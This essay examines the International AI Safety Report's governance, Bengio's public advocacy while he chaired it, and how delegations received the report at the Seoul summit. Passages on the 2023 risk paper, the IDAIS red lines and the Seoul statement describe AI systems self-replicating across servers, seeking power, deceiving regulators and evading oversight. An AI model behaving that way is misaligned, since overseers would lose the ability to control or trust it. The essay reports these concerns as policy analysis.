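The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both state that the experts writing them, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. This means that no government or company could order the writers to change anything. It is consistent with the chair's "final decision-making authority," which applies when people inside the project disagree.

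"Collectively" still overstates the writers' power, because the rules did not guarantee them a joint decision. They may have settled nearly everything by discussion, but a writer who lost an argument with Bengio had nobody to appeal to. The 2026 Report says that the writing team "jointly had full discretion". Its abstract is less precise, mentioning over 100 contributors and then giving full discretion to "these independent experts". That phrase seems to include government nominees, whose role, according to the report, was limited to technical feedback.

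The disclaimer separates the reports from the views of Bengio, the individual writers and advisers, and the governments that supported the work. Its wording about his "ultimate responsibility" comes almost unchanged from paragraph 16 of the rules.

Bengio had the last word on the text, but his task, like an encyclopaedia editor's, was to describe a field in which people disagree, and paragraph 8 obliged him to include positions he thought wrong. The original disclaimer that the report did not represent his views still went too far, because he plainly agreed with much of it. The looser wording of 2026 is more accurate. The disclaimer was also useful to governments, since it let a minister praise the report without accepting any particular finding.

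Bengio gave some of his own views inside the reports, in notes that the rules do not provide for. He signed these notes, so readers could see that the assessment was his. In the 2025 Report, he used one to discuss test results for OpenAI's o3 model, because the company had announced them after the writing period ended on 5 December 2024. He wrote that the trends "could have profound implications for AI risks", but also that there was no evidence yet about the model's real-world effects.

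### The Irish dissent

A dispute over objections from Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, shows how the procedure worked. Seoighe was deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder. In an interview before the Interim Report came out, the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he called the project crucial for avoiding a late rush to regulate. He later described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so the objections were probably not only his.

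Seoighe found the general tone of the Interim Report "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. He also wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulatory approaches that could reduce harms in these areas. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments, which developers would carry out before deploying a system, a "significant omission".

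Paragraph 31 required Bengio and the Secretariat to seek consensus among the panel members first. If meetings did not produce consensus, paragraph 32 let Bengio decide on the substance. He evidently did not change the draft enough to satisfy Seoighe. The Secretariat then had to share a near-final version with the panel and, under paragraph 33, offer anyone who still disagreed a footnote or a place in an appendix. Seoighe accepted, and the Interim Report ends with a page headed "Differing views", which contains two notes, both by Seoighe, and no reply from the chair.

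The other 31 members recorded no objections, but that does not mean they agreed with everything. In the executive summary, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Members who were also government officials had a particular reason to keep quiet, because readers might have taken a signed objection as a statement of national policy.

The right to dissent gave Seoighe no power over the text, but it put his criticism in the same document as the findings. Three months later, Pouget and colleagues quoted his complaint about the tone in arguing that the report concentrated on risks even though many countries and companies care at least as much about benefits.

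The 2025 Report's list of contents has no "Differing views" section. Paragraph 33 still applied, since the rules covered both versions of the first report, so the most likely explanation is that nobody asked to have a view noted. Seoighe gave part of the reason in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). He said that Ireland had objected to the treatment of fundamental rights in earlier drafts, and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. The report lists her among the senior advisers instead, but in either role an Irish critic had joined the project.

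Seoighe also seems to have accepted the tone. He told Silicon Republic that the report's job was to ask "what can go wrong?" and leave the rules to policymakers. His dissent may therefore have affected the second version more than the one in which it was printed, though his account does not show whether other members had unresolved objections they chose not to publish.

### What changed between the two rounds

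Bengio wrote in the chair's note at the end of the Interim Report that he had "intentionally excluded" input from private companies to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted only a very limited set of civil society organisations. The acknowledgements list five bodies that provided comments, all based in the UK, including the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the Secretariat.

Bengio could keep companies out of the groups he appointed, but he could not choose Japan's nominee to the panel, Kitano of Sony.

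For the next version, Bengio wanted companies and civil society to submit evidence. He pointed out that companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI and had produced research on risks that his writers cited. He also wanted the contributors to decide together what needed improving, and suggested reading the literature more widely and judging more frankly how convincing particular studies were. He wanted more space for the environment and for the "AI divide" between people who can benefit from the technology and people who cannot. He did not mention human rights or respond to the complaint about tone.

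| | Interim Report, May 2024 | 2025 Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | The same, plus the OECD |
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Companies | Deliberately excluded | 14 named reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu |
| Civil society | A "very limited set" of organisations | 19 named reviewers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and RAND |
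| Dissent on record | Two notes, both from Ireland | None |

The rules scheduled the second version for the last quarter of 2024, and in May the UK government still expected it by the end of the year. It came out about four weeks late. The larger number of reviewers may have contributed to the delay, but it also made the report harder to dismiss as the work of a small circle around the chair.

Admitting companies brought back the conflict of interest that Bengio had wanted to avoid. His safeguard was that they could comment but not decide. According to the UK government, the chair and the writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". The rules do not require the Secretariat to publish the comments, so readers, unlike those of an IPCC report, have no easy way to find out which sentences changed after Meta or Anthropic read them.

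### Did the rules change in 2025?

Paragraph 14 called for the rules to be reviewed and updated before any further report. The UK's web page for the rules under which Bengio worked logs only one change after February 2024, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The page still describes the option of noting dissenting views.

The organisation of the work nevertheless changed for the 2026 Report, which had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and a separate layer of chapter leads. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The reviewers included OpenAI, which had not been among them in 2025. The writers and the chair incorporated feedback "where appropriate". The description of this process lists the experts nominated by governments alongside the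 company reviewers and includes no special procedure for settling disagreements among those experts.

Under paragraph 15, everything in the 2024 rules about the chair's authority, the panel and disputes applied only to the first two versions of the first report. If the UK and the panel agreed new terms for the 2026 edition, they are not on the page with the 2024 rules. Bengio's authority over that edition is clearest in the report's disclaimer, which still gives him ultimate responsibility.

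## What did Bengio argue in public while he chaired the report?

While he chaired the report, Yoshua Bengio publicly asked governments to register the most powerful AI models, require developers to show that the models were safe, and prepare to halt the models' development. He also backed a California AI safety bill, endorsed international "red lines" for AI, and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The report's rules allowed him to do all this in his own name.

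Most of these demands rest on the principle that a company that builds a powerful system should have to show that it is safe, even before regulators have proof that it is dangerous. Bengio held this view before the UK commissioned him. The report could not make recommendations of this kind.

### A joint paper with the report's scientific lead

Bengio's most detailed list of demands is in a short paper that he and 23 co-authors released just before his appointment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, announced the paper on 24 October 2023 in a notice titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The co-authors included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The last co-author listed is Sören Mindermann, whom Bengio later made scientific lead of the Interim Report.

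*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, described two ways people might lose control of AI. In one, a system pursues a harmful goal, either because someone gave it that goal or because its developers failed to specify what they wanted. It then gains money and people's trust, and copies itself across servers as computer worms do. In the other, AI systems take over critical roles without any scheming on their part. Companies and armies that pay people to check every AI decision are slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, so they gradually stop checking. The co-authors thought either could end in mass loss of life or even human extinction.

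They made demands of governments, companies and public funders:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Regulators should require companies to register frontier systems during development and to report incidents. They should also protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers.
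- Regulators should be able to test advanced systems before release for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves, breaking into computers or helping someone make a pandemic pathogen.
- Safety standards should depend on what a model can do. Companies should have to show that their plans keep the risk acceptable, and should be legally liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
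- For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, limit the systems' autonomy and stop work on them until adequate protections exist.
- Until laws are in place, companies should publish "if-then commitments", which state what safety measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous capability.

These demands are more moderate than the six-month pause that Bengio had supported in March 2023. He and his co-authors wanted governments to have the power to stop a particular project, but did not ask them to use it yet. They wanted to spare small models and academic research from heavy regulation. They also addressed whether present or future harms should come first, writing that it was "*not* a question of either/or".

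Science published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, a few days after the Interim Report came out and just before the Seoul summit. Within about a week, the report's chair and its scientific lead had put their names to both the report, a survey that made no recommendations, and a paper that made many. A minister who read both could easily have taken the paper's recommendations as the report's missing conclusion.

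Bengio had a fair defence on the substance, because the demands were already public when he took the job. The journal may also have had more influence than he did over the publication date. His choice of Mindermann as scientific lead is harder to defend, because Bengio appointed him after they had written the paper together and so knew that Mindermann shared his views on regulation.

### Red lines in Beijing, Venice and London

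Bengio also campaigned alongside Chinese scientists. In October 2023 he, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The participants called for joint research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The meeting became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose website lists Bengio as a signatory of the first three statements. By the second meeting, he had led the UK's report for four months.

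That meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, about two months before the Interim Report came out. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

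The signatories wanted to enforce these limits through trade. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and adopt rules that matched a global standard. International auditors would judge whether those rules were good enough, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line, such as through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. The signatories also repeated the demand for a third of research budgets.

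On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the series. As an organiser's account of its own meeting, the announcement is weak evidence of what the officials thought, but it shows that Bengio was lobbying one of the governments behind the report while he was writing it.

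In September 2024 the group met in Venice and worked out how governments might check compliance. Gardels reprinted its three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The first was that states should set up an international body to coordinate their safety authorities and make sure that each country takes minimum precautions, such as registering models. The second was that developers whose models approach a red line should submit a "safety case", a structured argument, used in other safety-critical industries, that the system is unlikely to cause harm. States could require independent experts to approve this argument before the developer continues training or releases the model. The third was for independent global funds to pay for research on safety and verification.

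Some of the other signatories also had roles in the report. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, and Russell, a senior adviser, both signed the first three statements. These relationships may well have helped Bengio, since the report's claim to international backing depended on Chinese scientists taking it seriously. They also meant that some of the people advising him on drafts were campaigning with him at the same time.

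Bengio again signed the declaration at the fifth meeting, in London in 2026. It focused on nearer-term dangers, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously had. They asked states to coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models.

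### Whistleblowers and sceptics

Two weeks after the Seoul summit, Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not use contracts to stop staff from criticising them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and would support a culture of open criticism. They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

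The employees wrote that companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their protections, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. The same secrecy limited what Bengio's writers could assess, because they depended largely on published research.

A month later, on 9 July, Bengio made a much broader case on his website. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024) answered 13 objections, including the claims that human-level AI is centuries away, that treaties will not work and that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms.

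Bengio argued that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people would behave as its developers intend. He thought the stakes were so high and the timing so uncertain that people who see nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence, though he did not claim that a catastrophe was likely. He also pointed out that laws and treaties take years or decades to establish, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious may act too late.

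One objection is that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what a person does. Bengio replied that the chance was not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He conceded that such estimates are subjective and cannot be the only basis for policy, but compared them to economists' long-term forecasts, which people trust to some extent.

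Bengio told those who wanted to speed up AI research that it might be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than to risk everyone's life or freedom. He accepted that openly released models probably did more good than harm at the time, but wanted elected governments, not chief executives, to decide when that was no longer true. He said people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject drew attention away from existing human rights abuses. He thought that people concerned about those abuses and people concerned about catastrophic risks both wanted public oversight of AI, and were weakening each other by fighting.

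The essay is thoughtful, but publishing it carried some risk for a chair who had to describe disagreement fairly. Bengio wrote that opponents of regulation "are often those who have a financial or personal interest" in faster development. This may be true of many lobbyists, but it is a poor description of LeCun's scientific doubts, which Bengio treated more respectfully elsewhere in the essay. He also wrote that the Bletchley and Seoul summits had reached a consensus on investment in safety, "regulation and treaties". The governments at Bletchley, at least, had not agreed to that, and the host had argued against rushing to regulate.

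### The California bill

In August 2024 Bengio campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that legislators were still deciding on. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February. The bill would have required companies that trained very large models to test them rigorously for safety and take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

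On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig urged Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature to support the bill (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). TIME had the letter exclusively, which gave it an audience beyond Sacramento. The professors called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it included no licensing regime.

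Bengio had called for licensing in 2023, but he later recommended a bill partly because it left licensing out. This is typical of policy entrepreneurs, who will usually accept a modest measure that can pass instead of holding out for an ideal one.

Eight days later, Bengio (2024) replied in Fortune to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist who had criticised the bill. He described the bill as "light touch" and said its compliance requirements were not onerous. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

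Bengio clearly fit Pielke's definition of an issue advocate here. He wanted one outcome, addressed the people who could deliver it and argued with a named opponent while his writers were preparing the 2025 Report. But he did so openly, so this was not the stealth advocacy Pielke objects to.

He later signed a letter supporting another Californian bill, SB 813. In *The Merits of SB 813*, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" and a pragmatic way to raise safety standards while preserving innovation.

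### The Manhattan Declaration

The Manhattan Declaration was the statement closest to the report in tone. It came out of a meeting at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2024, and Bengio co-sponsored it with Alondra Nelson, one of his senior advisers. It sets out ten principles for developing and governing AI, and 21 researchers and policy experts signed it (Mila, 2024).

The signatories came from very different parts of the field, and included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, James Manyika of Google and Yi Zeng. They called for global scientific cooperation, the participation of researchers from every region, and attention to present harms and possible future catastrophes. They wanted developers to put safety and social benefit ahead of "rapid advancement at any cost".

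None of this would have required a government to pass a law. The signatories backed international efforts to develop "evidence-based governance frameworks", but did not choose one. They cited the Interim Report among the developments that showed the need for a shared understanding of AI. A government that disliked licences and red lines could have agreed with nearly all of the text, which is probably why people with such different priorities signed it.

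### LawZero and the campaigns of 2025

On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched his non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal and became its co-president and scientific director. It had raised about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Eric Schmidt had been one of the first to propose an IPCC for AI.

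LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals of its own and only explain and predict. Leading companies, by contrast, are building agents, which pursue goals and act in the world with little supervision. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for such agents. Before an agent acts, it would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

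In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said he had known some of the arguments about AI safety from books and conversations, but did not take them seriously until after ChatGPT, when he began to think about his children's future.

Leading LawZero gave Bengio an interest in the debate that signing letters had not. The organisation had staff, a budget and a technical proposal, and it would raise money more easily if governments and donors took loss of control seriously. In February 2026 The Globe and Mail reported that the Canadian government, one of those behind the report, had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, with more than $100 million reportedly under discussion. Bengio does not stand to profit as a company owner would, but readers of a chapter on loss of control have good reason to want to know about the connection.

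He continued to sign public appeals. In September 2025 he joined more than 200 people in calling for international red lines on AI, in a statement timed for the UN General Assembly. The signatories included the economist Joseph Stiglitz and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Maria Ressa, his future co-chair at the UN, also supported the appeal. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* described it as unlikely to change policy much, largely because the United States opposed such measures.

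On 22 October, the same month the First Key Update came out, Bengio signed his most drastic appeal. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* described it as a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with more than 1,500 signatures. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The signatories warned of economic upheaval, loss of human control, threats to civil liberties and possible extinction.

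Russell and Bengio described the proposal's demands differently. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Bengio said new AI systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If that is the condition for going ahead, the proposal differs little from a ban in practice, because Bengio says nobody yet knows how to meet it.

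### How Bengio separated his roles

Bengio usually signed with his academic titles and left out the report. The table lists the texts that show most clearly how he described himself or how organisers described him.

| Date | Text | Addressed to | Description of Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Paper by Bengio and colleagues on managing AI risks | Governments, companies and public funders | Université de Montréal, Mila, Canada CIFAR AI Chair |
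| 4 June 2024 | Letter by Hilton and colleagues | AI companies | Name only |
| 9 July 2024 | Essay by Bengio | Sceptics and the general public | Chair of the report, in the opening paragraph |
| 7 August 2024 | Letter by Bengio and colleagues on SB 1047 | California's governor and legislative leaders | Professor |
| 15 August 2024 | Fortune article by Bengio | Readers of Fortune, in reply to Li | "Fellow AI researcher" |
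| 22 September 2024 | Manhattan Declaration, published by Mila | Researchers, policymakers and UN member states | Professor, scientific director of Mila, Canada CIFAR AI Chair |
| 2025 | Letter by Hinton and colleagues on SB 813 | Californian policymakers | Université de Montréal and Mila |

"Canada CIFAR AI Chair" is a Canadian research post and has nothing to do with chairing the report.

The website of the International Dialogues (IDAIS) separates Bengio's roles less clearly. Its profile of him lists his chairmanship of the report next to the statements he signed, so a visitor could easily think he signed as chair. But the profiles are newer than the first statements. Hinton's includes the Nobel Prize he won in October 2024, seven months after the Beijing meeting. The page therefore shows how the organisers later presented Bengio, not how he signed at the time.

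Using other titles did little to separate Bengio's advocacy from his role as chair. Californian politicians could easily find out that the professor who wrote to them also led a report for 30 governments. Some of the texts also combined the two roles. The Manhattan Declaration listed Bengio as a professor but cited the report he chaired to support its case. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), the slides for an October 2025 talk, gave his university, LawZero and Mila titles and drew on the report for trends in AI capabilities. Bengio then added his own forecast of human-level planning within five years, which he extrapolated from a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

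Bengio mixed his roles as chair and advocate most in his July 2024 essay. He introduced himself as the report's chair and then referred readers to the report at least seven times while he argued for regulation, treaties and precaution. Some of these references were fair to other views. On whether AI systems might develop a drive to preserve themselves, for example, he directed readers to the range of expert opinion in the report as well as to the evidence for his own view. But overall, he used the report as a source for his many recommendations, although it made none itself.

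Bengio also strayed into advocacy when writing as chair. In a post on his website introducing the Interim Report, he explained that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested". Then, among its main takeaways, he wrote that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" to shape the course of AI as soon as possible. He did not name any policies, but telling readers to act quickly goes beyond summarising evidence.

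By 2026 he had more formal ways to keep the roles apart. An "Office of the Chair" issued the press release for the 2026 Report, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). In the interview that day, Transformer marked two answers as coming from Bengio the researcher. In one, he argued for an international agreement. The other was about whether anyone would solve the alignment problem (making AI do what its developers intend) before AI transforms society. He said "I really don't know" and that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the work to others.

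The answers that Transformer did not mark were mostly about evidence and the state of safeguards. Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that tools for attacking computer systems had improved much faster than ways to detect and block such attacks. But he also said that this put the ball in policymakers' hands, and complained that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or political power got too little attention. He seems to have thought that he could say as chair that governments had a problem to deal with, but could say what they should do about it only as a researcher. That distinction is reasonable but harder to keep in a headline than in an interview, and Transformer used the remark about policymakers as its title.

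Similarly, members of the UN panel Bengio joined more recently work "in their personal capacity", as Mila put it, and do not represent a government, company or institution.

Bengio came closest to explaining why he both campaigned and chaired the report in the July 2024 essay. He argued that a treaty on AI needs a common interest among the countries that sign it and a way to verify that they comply. To have that common interest, governments must "truly understand the risks", and he expected scientific syntheses like the report to help. He had told Hemmadi much the same the day after his appointment. On this account the two roles support each other, because governments that the report informs are more likely to act. That explains why a campaigner would want the job, but it is less reassuring to a government that doubts the need for a treaty, since Bengio had said in advance where he expected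 a better understanding of the evidence to lead.

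## How did delegations at Seoul receive the interim report?

Governments at the AI Seoul Summit responded politely to the Interim Report but tied no specific commitment to it. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union "noted" its publication. The leaders of ten of those countries and the EU said they intended to use assessments like it to guide their policies "where appropriate". China had a nominee on the report's panel and sent a delegation to Seoul, but joined neither group.

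### What delegates could have read beforehand

The UK published the report on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. The government's announcement, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), gave a lot of space to disagreements among experts. It described the report as highlighting "a lack of universal agreement among AI experts" about what current systems can do, how they will develop and how likely extreme risks are.

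In *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report* (2024), techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, also mentioned "notable disagreement" and called the report an overview rather than a set of "confident or conclusive views". Because developers have improved models largely by adding computing power, techUK thought the report "underscores the importance of continued investment" in computing infrastructure, a lesson Bengio is unlikely to have intended.

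Other coverage left the disagreement out. Kim and Chan's (2024) Associated Press article, *Things to know about an AI safety summit in Seoul*, listed the dangers in the report, including fraud on a larger scale, new bioweapons, biased hiring and lost jobs. The Logic gave a similar list and called the concerns "well-worn". Ministers who had read only the newspapers might therefore have expected a list of familiar worries, without the disagreement among experts conveyed in the UK's announcement.

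Bengio hoped that disagreement among experts would lead to more research rather than delay regulation. In his foreword to the Interim Report, he wrote that by dissecting experts' differences "we pave the way for informed policy-making". The head of the Seoul office of the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, was gloomier after the summit. He wrote in the foundation's *Why AI Regulation is so Difficult* that on many points the experts agreed only that "a universal consensus is far away", and that this made regulation much harder.

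### The session on 22 May

The report was not on the leaders' agenda. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' video meeting on 21 May. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a few participants would describe how they were fulfilling the promises they made at Bletchley.

The organisers put the report on the programme for the next day, when ministers met in person in Seoul under Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary. In the first of two sessions, "action to strengthen AI safety", delegates were to draw on the report to discuss emerging risks, ways to reduce them and plans for the full edition. The second session covered energy, jobs and disinformation.

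Bengio later wrote that the report "was delivered at the Seoul AI Summit on May 22". The programme does not name a presenter, and the UK government's list of participants includes Mila but no individuals, so neither document shows whether Bengio addressed the ministers himself.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does not mention the interim report in its account of the session, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). According to this account, Nishida introduced Japan's three-month-old AI Safety Institute and promised to work with other countries on compatible standards for assessing risk. He also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on how developers of advanced AI should behave.

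### What the three texts say

Governments adopted three texts at Seoul, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Text | Who joined | Wording on the report | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU | None | No mention |
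| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate" | Intention to use it |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of the same ten countries and of Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, with the EU | "We note the publication" | Noted, with support for future reports |

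The leaders did not mention Bengio's report in the Declaration itself, which is a little surprising because they did say they looked forward to the final report of another expert group, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. They may have thought the annex covered Bengio's report well enough.

In the annex, the leaders said they intended to build on a shared understanding of the science "through assessments such as the International AI Safety Report", already using the name that the series officially took in 2025. This is the strongest reference in any of the texts because it gives the report a role in helping the leaders guide and align their policies. But they stated only an intention, named the report only as an example, and added "where appropriate", so a government could have ignored every finding without going against the annex.

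The ministers chose a weaker verb, "note", for the report itself. In diplomatic drafting, to "note" a document usually means to acknowledge that it exists without approving of it, whereas "welcome" would have signalled approval. They used warmer language in the previous paragraph, where they "commend" the UK and South Korea for their work as co-chairs.

In their next sentence, which was more valuable to Bengio, the 27 governments resolved "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" and looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. This put them on record as wanting the work to continue, but did not commit them to any of the report's findings. None of the texts thanks or names Bengio, though Donelan thanked him in her foreword to the report.

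The UK then described the outcome more generously than the ministers had. In the summit's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government wrote that the report "will continue to underpin this shared approach to AI safety science", although no other delegation had agreed to the word "underpin".

The ministers took a fairly strong position on loss of control without citing the report. They recognised that AI able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The report's summary had described the likelihood of losing control as a matter of debate. The ministers did not contradict this, since they did not say how likely such risks were, and they asked for more data on systems that act with little supervision. Their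 wording on replication is closer to the first of the red lines that Bengio had signed in Beijing in March than to the cautious language of his report, but this is weak evidence that they drew on the red lines, because researchers who test models were already using similar terms.

### Where China stood

According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, China could not have signed the leaders' texts because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' day, as they had at Bletchley. Its delegation attended on 22 May and, in the UK's words, "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". But China is not on the UK's or Japan's list of those who adopted the Ministerial Statement, and the law firm Freshfields also reported that China was not among the 27. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that no Chinese official attended and that Chinese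 representatives signed ministerial statements, but the official records contradict both claims.

Of the 20 governments on the UK's list of participants, only China did not join the Ministerial Statement. This was a step back, since China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, but it was not necessarily a verdict on the report. The statement also covered risk thresholds, cooperation between safety institutes and human rights law, and China could have objected to any of these. Its relations with Washington were also poor. Kim and Chan reported that at talks on AI in Geneva earlier that month, Chinese officials had complained of American "restrictions and pressure".

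Yi Zeng, a prominent Chinese scientist and China's nominee to the panel, was enthusiastic about the report. In the UK's announcement, he said he was glad that the writers had incorporated "my major suggestions" and called the report "a good starting point", although he did not expect anyone to be able to prevent all the risks it described. Zeng had signed the Beijing red lines with Bengio. His praise does not show what the Chinese government thought of the report.

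Brazil and Ireland also had nominees on the panel but did not join the statement. Neither is on the list of participants. There is no sign that Ireland's published dissent contributed to its absence from the statement, and the EU joined anyway.

### What individual governments emphasised

Donelan treated the report as proof that the Bletchley summit had worked, so praise for it was also praise for British diplomacy and her own part in it. In the UK's announcement, she reminded readers that she had commissioned Bengio herself, and she expected his team's work to play "a substantial role" in the discussions at Seoul. In her foreword, she called the report a testament to the "Bletchley Effect", her term for the power of bringing brilliant people together. She used the phrase again when the Seoul summit closed.

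South Korea wanted a broader conversation. Lee wrote in his foreword that the report would provide "vital groundwork for global collaboration", and he hoped that experts would hold "balanced discussions" and find ways of reducing risk that were "acceptable and tailored to the specific context of both developed and developing countries". Scientists can estimate how well a safeguard works, but whether a country finds it acceptable is a political question, which the experts' terms did not really allow them to answer.

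In his closing remarks, Yoon similarly said the leaders shared the view that AI's risks and opportunities must be balanced, and had agreed on safety, innovation and inclusion as their goals, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Interim Report was a poor fit for this agenda because, by design, it did not fully assess AI's benefits. It could inform the discussion of safety but offered much less on innovation, which South Korea had added to the programme.

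The United States focused on institutions. On 21 May the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, published a strategy for the US AI Safety Institute and announced plans for a network of similar bodies. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* cites the Statement of Intent as a foundation for the network but does not mention the report. Raimondo also wanted "the rules of the road on AI" to come from societies that uphold human rights. The report, by contrast, was meant to give countries that disagree about such things a common account of the evidence.

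France had endorsed all three texts and would host the next summit, where Bengio was due to deliver the full report. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics there. CSIS inferred from President Emmanuel Macron's recent speeches, which focused on talent, infrastructure and investment, that safety might be reduced to part of a discussion about governance.

India joined only the Ministerial Statement, so it noted the report along with the other signatories. The UK's announcement quotes five members of the Expert Advisory Panel, from Australia, China, Israel, Spain and Ukraine, and none from India, France or the United States. All five praised the report highly, but for different things. Bronwyn Fox, of Australia's national science agency, called it "brave and insightful" and wanted future editions to include the experience of First Nations peoples. Oleksii Molchanovskyi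 of Ukraine saw it as a foundation for strategies to apply AI. The five had helped to shape the report, and the UK selected the quotations, so their comments are weak evidence of what their governments thought.

### Did the Seoul commitments draw on the report?

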